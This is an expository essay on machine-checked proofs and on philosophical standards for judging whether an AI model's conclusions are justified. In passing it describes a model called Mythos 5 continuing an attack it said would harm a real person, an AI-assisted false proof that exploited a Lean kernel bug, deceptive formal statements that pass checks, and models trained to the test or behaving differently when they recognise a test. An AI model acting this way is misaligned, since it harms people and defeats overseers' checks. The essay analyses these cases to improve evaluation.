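Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The proof Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor before publishing it in 1995 (Bailey, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof, working largely on its own for 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500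 intermediate theorems.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it passed. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formalisation, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. He was impressed instead that AI could now formalise thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days. He expects machines to start finding incomplete arguments in the literature.

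The classification of finite simple groups soon provided an example. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff, directing dozens of AI agents, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

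Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 deviations from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial involved a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

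Group theorists had therefore believed a true theorem partly because of a faulty argument. Experts often have a good sense of which theorems are true, so this wasn't pure luck. But that sense hadn't revealed the fault, and nobody is likely to recheck a step that seems right to everyone. Sometimes formal checking reassures mathematicians. According to slides from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs until a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. The team did so without fully understanding the proof.

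The agents in both of these AI projects had a human proof to follow, but there was none for the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains the background. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number. The transformation therefore maps the line through that vector into itself, which makes the line an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero.

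The invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces has a negative answer. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal Claude model, together with a Lean proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check. The auditors rebuilt the code from scratch, and three separate kernels accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement was specifically about Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces.

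### Knowledge without observation

A model found the counterexample through long internal reasoning, the same kind of process that led Mythos 5 and Brooks's ChatGPT astray. It didn't need to observe anything, because the problem isn't about the physical world. BonJour's Observation Requirement also exempts claims that are a matter of pure thought. The 2025 olympiad models needed a check independent of their own sense that the argument was coherent, rather than more observations.

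The kernel checks a proof only against axioms and definitions, so it arguably tests only a kind of coherence. But the writer of the proof can't change those rules to rescue a bad step. Mythos 5 could stretch the word "simulation" to cover whatever it found on the internet, whereas in Lean, once 2, 5 and addition are defined, no reinterpretation will make 2 + 2 equal 5. The kernel's verdict also depends on the proof, as grounding requires, because replacing a valid step with an invalid one would change the verdict.

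Hardly anyone will read 43 million lines of Lean, so most people's confidence in the classification now depends partly on the kernel. Like BonJour's thermometer, the kernel can inform someone who has good reason to think it accurate, even though it understands nothing.

Kernels can fail. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof, written with AI assistance, exploited a bug that left part of a definition unchecked. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Two checkers with different faults will seldom pass the same bad proof by accident, but this is less reassuring when a capable model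 may be searching for a proof that passes both.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved that it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The chain of justification therefore still ends in a few assumptions, but they don't depend on how convincing any particular proof seems.

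### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what readers think it does. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post on Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

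The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it can turn a very hard problem into an easy one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version for even numbers from 6 upwards. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The misleading statement in effect required the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, rather than the sum to equal the target, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every target. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement was true. Sonny likewise found that three of seven deceptive or honest test files contained misleading definitions that every kernel accepted, and that could be detected only by reading them.

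Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a few lines to state, so its definitions are easy to read. The classification's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof went through. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. This is a good inference to the best explanation, although the proof might still go through if a definition added something superfluous to the list.

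Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

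Even when a formal proof establishes the intended theorem, it may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean's check confirmed that the statement was true, but the original argument was still wrong.

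Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five and reaches its conclusion differently. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't say that the paper is wrong, but they say its own argument still needs ordinary review. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, also found intermediate results that differed from the cited papers, but none of the differences revealed a mathematical error.

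A paper can therefore differ from its Lean code, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers differed from its calculation. But anyone can inspect the Lean proof, whereas Haiku's calculation was visible only through imperfect tools.

### Questions without a checker

Formal proofs can also establish facts about software, but only the facts that someone specified. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a formally verified data-compression program. Automated testing with malformed inputs found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumed to be correct. A passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) mentions a second bug, which let an attacker make the program unavailable. The proofs hadn't ruled it out because the specification didn't cover it.

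Most questions outside mathematics and software have no such checker, because nobody can write down in advance everything that would settle them. Lean could verify that a sales report covering half a day will show half the usual orders if orders arrive evenly, but someone would still have to open the report's settings to find out whether last night's report covered half a day.

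## Proposed standards for justified inference by a model

When no program can check a model's conclusion, people who rely on the model need another way to judge whether the conclusion was justified. Philosophers have proposed several standards for human beliefs, and researchers have begun to adapt them for AI. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation is a good test case because the belief was false but the model's instructions supported it.

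### Reliability

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, one that mostly leads to true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1979, added that the person must not have another reliable process that would have led them to drop the belief if they had also used it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The New Evil Demon Problem*).

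Reliabilism ties justification directly to truth, and people can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model understands anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, where they hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

Reliabilism doesn't specify which process counts when a belief results from more than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has completed 10,000 exercises whose prompts described a simulation, and that 9,990 of the prompts were correct. "Believing the prompt" is then 99.9% reliable. But if the model reached websites with genuine security certificates in 20 of those exercises, including all ten in which the prompt was wrong, "believing the prompt after seeing genuine certificates" is only 50% reliable.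 A single belief can result from both processes. Ernest Sosa's *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* lists the problem of choosing between them, the "generality problem", among three main problems for the theory.

Goldman's second condition helps in assessing Mythos 5's belief that the system was simulated. Fresh instances of the model recognised most of the same tool outputs as signs of a real system, so the model had another way of judging them that would have counted heavily against its belief. The condition applies only if that way of judging is reliable, which means fresh instances must also recognise simulated systems as simulated.

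### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. It explains what was wrong in the shop example, where the model would have blamed the checkout whether or not the checkout had broken.

Under Nozick's sensitivity condition, though, a model can know that it is on the real internet without knowing that it isn't in a perfect replica. Suppose it correctly believes that it is on the real internet. If it weren't, it would probably be in an ordinary practice network and would notice the crude imitations, so this belief is sensitive. Its belief that it isn't in a perfect replica is not sensitive, because a perfect replica would look the same. Nozick accepted such results, but many philosophers regard them as a reason to reject the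 condition.

Sosa and Duncan Pritchard prefer a condition called safety, on which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Nobody could easily have built a replica of the whole internet for one exercise, so the belief that one isn't in a replica is safe. But applying this condition requires deciding which mistakes could easily have happened, which brings back much of the generality problem. For mathematics, the standard must also consider whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief. Otherwise even a lucky guess at a theorem would count as safe, because a theorem could never have been false.

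Sensitivity and safety are conditions for knowledge, and every false belief fails both. They therefore can't be used to distinguish a deceived model that reasoned well from one that reasoned badly.

### The new evil demon problem

Descartes imagined a demon that gave him false experiences of a world. In 1983 Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer turned this old sceptical story into an objection to reliabilism. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, tells a modern version. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Her mental duplicate, Vicki, floats in a vat while a computer feeds her identical experiences. Vicki also believes that she is in a park, and she has no way to detect the deception. The argument goes like this:

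1. Vicki's beliefs are as justified as Norma's.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. Therefore a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Internalists, who hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, accept the conclusion. Vicki responds to her experiences as she should, and nobody can point to a step where her reasoning goes wrong.

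Reliabilists disagree about how to answer. Some reject the first premise. They grant that Vicki is rational, or at least blameless, but deny that her beliefs are justified, because those beliefs have no chance of being true. On this view she has an excuse, like someone who does something wrong out of blameless ignorance.

Other reliabilists try to count Vicki's beliefs as justified because perception is reliable somewhere else. In 1986 Goldman proposed that a process need only be reliable in "normal worlds", which match our general beliefs about the actual one. He abandoned this within two years, partly because of an example about creatures who sense their surroundings through clairvoyance waves, much as people use light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance wouldn't work in a normal world. He then distinguished strong justification, which requires reliability, from weak justification,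 which Vicki has because she is blameless. BonJour objected that Vicki seems just as justified as Norma, and that a lesser kind of justification doesn't explain this.

Sosa answers that Vicki's beliefs come from abilities that are reliable in *our* actual world. Graham replies that this makes justification depend on who is speaking, since the clairvoyant creatures would be right to call their beliefs justified even though we would be right to deny it.

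Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer instead judge reliability by a person's "home world", roughly the environments that gave their thoughts their content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection about someone who lives normally until the age of thirty, when a demon begins to deceive them. If their perception still counts as reliable because it was reliable in their home world, the demon's arrival makes no difference to their justification. The same problem would arise for a model whose home world was a set of simulated training environments, because its habit of assuming it is in a simulation would still count as reliable on the real internet.

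Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguish between a justified believer and a justified belief. Vicki is justified as a believer because she reasons as well as Norma, but her beliefs are not justified because their source is unreliable. Critics reply that if a person is justified in believing something, their belief is justified. Whichever side is right about the word "justified", the distinction is useful to people who run AI models. They can use it to decide whether a model needs a better prompt because it reasoned well from a false one, or better training because it reasoned badly.

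### Why a false prompt does not excuse what follows

Mythos 5 took the real internet for a simulation, the opposite of Vicki's mistake of taking a simulation for the real world. Someone could give two copies of a model the same prompt, but run one in a practice network and accidentally connect the other to the internet. As long as both copies receive the same tool outputs, they reason equally well. An internalist should say that they are equally justified in believing the prompt, although only one of them is right.

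The comparison fails once the outputs differ. Vicki never sees a sign of the deception from her computer, so she has no defeater to ignore. The connected copy sees genuine certificates and familiar websites that the other copy doesn't, and on an internalist view this new evidence can change what it is justified in believing. A reliabilist can reach the same conclusion using Goldman's second condition, if the model had a reliable way to recognise those signs. Philosophers who disagree about Vicki can therefore agree that the prompt justified Mythos 5's belief at first and that later evidence removed the justification. Anthropic also became less forgiving of the model between July and September.

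Compaction creates a further problem for internalists, because the summary that replaced the transcript presented Mythos 5's false belief as established. If only present evidence counts, a model could regain justification for a belief by losing the record of its defeaters. Reliabilism handles this better because, on that view, justification depends on the belief's whole history, including the process that wrote the summary.

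### Haack's crossword

Susan Haack's *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) combines foundationalism and coherentism in a view she calls foundherentism. She compares justified belief to a crossword, in which an entry must fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. Experience provides the clues, and a person's other beliefs provide the crossing entries. For Haack, justification also depends on how secure the reasons for a belief are, independently of that belief, and on how much of the relevant evidence they include.

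This view is attractive because it explains how beliefs can support one another while staying connected to the world. It also explains what went wrong in the shop, where the model's conclusions fit together but it had never read the evidence in the payment records.

Critics question how an experience, which isn't a claim, can support a claim. A language model has a more practical version of this problem, because it receives both the clues and its own entries as text. A model that invents a log line and later relies on it is treating its own entry as a clue. The crossword standard therefore works for models only if something outside the model, such as the software that runs its tools, records which lines came from the world.

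Chacón Sartori objects that Haack's crossword analogy leaves out action, since someone might fill in the right word without being able to use it in a sentence. This is a little unfair to Haack, who was explaining justified belief, not successful action, but a standard for agents needs to cover what they do.

### Coherence, grounding and basing

Chacón Sartori's own standard, "integrated justification", requires that the model's reasoning be consistent, that its explanation track the observable causes, and that its action result from that explanation. Its main advantage is separating failures that look alike from outside. A model that meets only the consistency requirement is a "competent confabulator" if its actions happen to work, while one that also tracks the causes but can't act on its explanation offers an "impotent diagnosis".

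He claims his experiments establish that each part is necessary, but they show only that failures occurred when he judged a part to be missing. His evidence that basing was missing is also doubtful. In the training task, the model correctly noticed unstable gradients and capped them, which made things worse. The model may well have based that action on its diagnosis, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug based on a correct diagnosis and find that it doesn't work.

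The standard is also hard to apply to skills that people can't put into words. Chacón Sartori describes a master craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't explain why, and says she has basing but not coherence or grounding. Yet he defines basing as action that results from an explanation, and she has no explanation. If acting from experience also counts as basing, a model might likewise act on good grounds that its explanation omits or gets wrong. Chacón Sartori leaves open whether his three parts are sufficient, and suggests that self-correction and sensitivity to changed circumstances may also be needed.

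### Stating what would prove a claim wrong

Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI agent should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, a requirement they call falsifiability.

The best feature of requiring a model to state what would change its mind is that it can commit the model before the evidence arrives. Suppose Mythos 5 had written at the start that it would stop believing it was in a simulation if it reached the real PyPI registry. It could still have claimed later that the registry was a replica, but anyone reading the transcript would have seen that it had changed its claim. Such changes are sometimes right. Astronomers kept Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. The requirement should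 therefore allow a model to add an assumption if it says so and describes how to test it.

A model can also nominally satisfy the requirement by naming a condition that will never occur. A useful condition has to be reasonably likely if the claim is false and unlikely if it is true. "I would change my mind if the operator told me the target was real" fails this test when the operator is equally mistaken.

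A more serious worry is that the stated conditions may not influence what the model does. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may rationalise a conclusion after the fact, and that a long explanation can make users trust a system more than they should. But unlike most explanations, a stated condition implies a prediction about the model itself, which a tester can check by bringing the condition about and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

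### Defeater-sensitivity as a testable condition

The same idea can be made into a general test. A tester takes a conclusion that a model has reached and an action that depends on it, then resamples the model with edited evidence. The model is defeater-sensitive, for the kinds of edit tested, if it meets three requirements:

- **Relevant changes:** when the edited evidence no longer supports the conclusion, the model withdraws it or lowers its confidence accordingly.
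- **Irrelevant changes:** when an edit has no bearing on the conclusion, the model keeps it.
- **Action:** the model's action changes to fit its new conclusion and confidence.

The first two requirements have to be scored together. The rates below are invented to show why.

| Model | Changes after relevant edits | Changes after irrelevant edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
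| Easily swayed | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Discriminating | 85% | 5% | 80 points |

Evidence-grounded accuracy, the measure used for the gene agents, covers much of the first requirement but doesn't involve action. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) provides evidence on the second. The language models it tested were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but irrelevant evidence reduced both their confidence and accuracy. They also responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence.

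A model's actions should be scored separately from its stated view, as Mythos 5 shows. When Anthropic made the evidence look more real, the model's stated view changed a great deal but its behaviour hardly changed. A test of its stated view alone would have made it look responsive to the evidence.

The tester has to decide beforehand how each edit should affect the model, which depends on background knowledge. A model that rejects one odd reading because it contradicts well-established biology may be reasoning correctly. The expected change should therefore depend on the likelihood ratio and on how confident the model could reasonably be at the start. The model may also need to change its action even when its conclusion stays the same, since a small chance of harming a stranger can be enough reason to stop.

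### Training to the test

A developer could train a model on known edits until it passed the tests. The model might learn to answer "insufficient data" when a gene is missing but still ignore a missing payment record. No finite set of tests can rule this out, because a model could respond properly only to the cases in that set.

The condition is still useful when a model has been trained to meet it, because training is also how a model would acquire the right disposition. To check whether the behaviour carries over to new cases, testers can keep whole types of evidence out of training, write new edits for each evaluation, and make the tasks resemble ordinary work. Passing would then be evidence of a general disposition, though a model that recognised the tests could still behave differently elsewhere.

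### Misleading defeaters

Too much sensitivity can also make a model easy to mislead. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) describes an agent that correctly concludes from a software library's code that attackers can exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective but finds no particular error, and the warning happens to be wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that one isn't justified in doing so.

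Philosophers disagree about what an agent should give up when a credible but misleading warning casts doubt on its reasoning. On one view, the agent is no longer justified in believing its conclusion. Michael Titelbaum holds that the agent should keep the conclusion and reject the mistaken assessment of its reasoning. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that the agent can be justified in believing both, but that ignoring credible warnings still shows a bad disposition, since such warnings are usually right. Ignoring only the misleading ones would be better, but she thinks people can't normally do that, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

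Agolli argues that an AI agent might be justified in keeping a conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects, because the process that decides whether to keep it could use information about errors that the self-assessment can't use. An assessor's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy when it disagrees with the agent. Suppose an agent reaches 100 conclusions, 90 of them sound, and an assessor judges 90% of the sound conclusions and 90% of the unsound ones correctly. It will reject nine of the ten unsound conclusions and nine of the 90 sound ones, so discarding every conclusion it rejects would remove as many sound conclusions as unsound ones.

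Rewarding agreement between the two parts wouldn't solve this, because the assessor could learn to approve everything. Agolli suggests that a warning should instead lead the agent to check its conclusion, qualify its report or delay acting, but not to abandon the conclusion automatically. This fits the third requirement above. An agent that suspects its target is real can pause before it has settled the question. But pausing can also do harm, and if unsupported warnings could stop an agent indefinitely, an attacker could use them to do so. The agent should give a warning less weight if the source would have sent it whether or not the conclusion was sound.

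### Incentives or architecture

Some researchers doubt that language models can meet any such standard. The dispute began when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

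Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good guide to how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the data.

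Later training can correct many of these errors, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect this score from guessing:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so with a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

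Kalai and colleagues tested this on 4,326 factual questions. They had each of four models answer every question twice and withhold its answer if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method improved the scores of all four models under every rule they tried.

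Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that the cause lies in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They argue that a transformer continues patterns in text, so it tracks coherence and can't detect when a coherent sentence lacks support. Even "I don't know", they say, is a learned pattern. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that these systems have no internal way to test or withdraw a claim, so plausibility takes the place of justification.

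Ackermann and Emanuilov support their view with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's answers against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answers got through. This shows that an outside check works well where a reliable database exists. But most questions have no such database, and the tests don't rule out other ways to reduce errors.

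Current evidence counts against the strong form of their claim. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they didn't know a species. The models' rates of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. An architecture that most language models share can't easily explain such a large difference. The test did invite the models to decline, and an invented name may be easier for them to recognise than a gap in their knowledge of a real species. But even if declining is only a learned pattern, the best models have learned to decline when they should, which is what the standard requires.

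The incentive account also has limits. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored below zero without the consistency check. They would have done better by never answering, so stating the incentive isn't enough to make a model judge its own uncertainty well. Kalai and colleagues also accept that a model's design causes some errors, such as miscounting letters, which happens partly because models receive text as tokens.

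Both sides agree that predicting text creates a tendency to fill gaps with plausible falsehoods, but they disagree about whether training can correct it. The evidence so far suggests that training can correct much of this tendency. Anthropic's experiment also supports this, since rewarding Mythos 5 for accepting failure reduced its biased reasoning. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that training can't supply a fact the model has never encountered, so the model has to look for such facts outside its own text, as Gemini did when it searched for the date.

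### Whether there are beliefs to justify

Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that models have no beliefs or knowledge, so assessing their justification at all is a mistake. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is more moderate. It denies that models have human-like understanding or unified beliefs, but allows the word "belief" for a carefully specified functional role.

On the functional view, a model has a belief if attributing one to it helps predict what it will say and do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it does in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a secret enemy), and predictions of social science experiments. For each case, they requested 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then estimated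 a single number from some of a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other outputs.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, which suggests one degree of belief captured most of what the outputs had in common. The models' degrees of belief also changed as they reasoned, so it can make sense to attribute a belief to one running instance rather than to the model as a whole.

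This is good evidence that "belief" can be a useful term for capable models, at least on yes-or-no questions. It doesn't show that the beliefs are grounded, since a model could make the same mistake consistently in its bets and answers. The term may also be less useful for long tasks. In the British tests, Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and continue the attack anyway. It may have had no settled belief about the harm, or had one and ignored it. A defeater test would detect the failure in either case, because it compares what the model says and does under different evidence.
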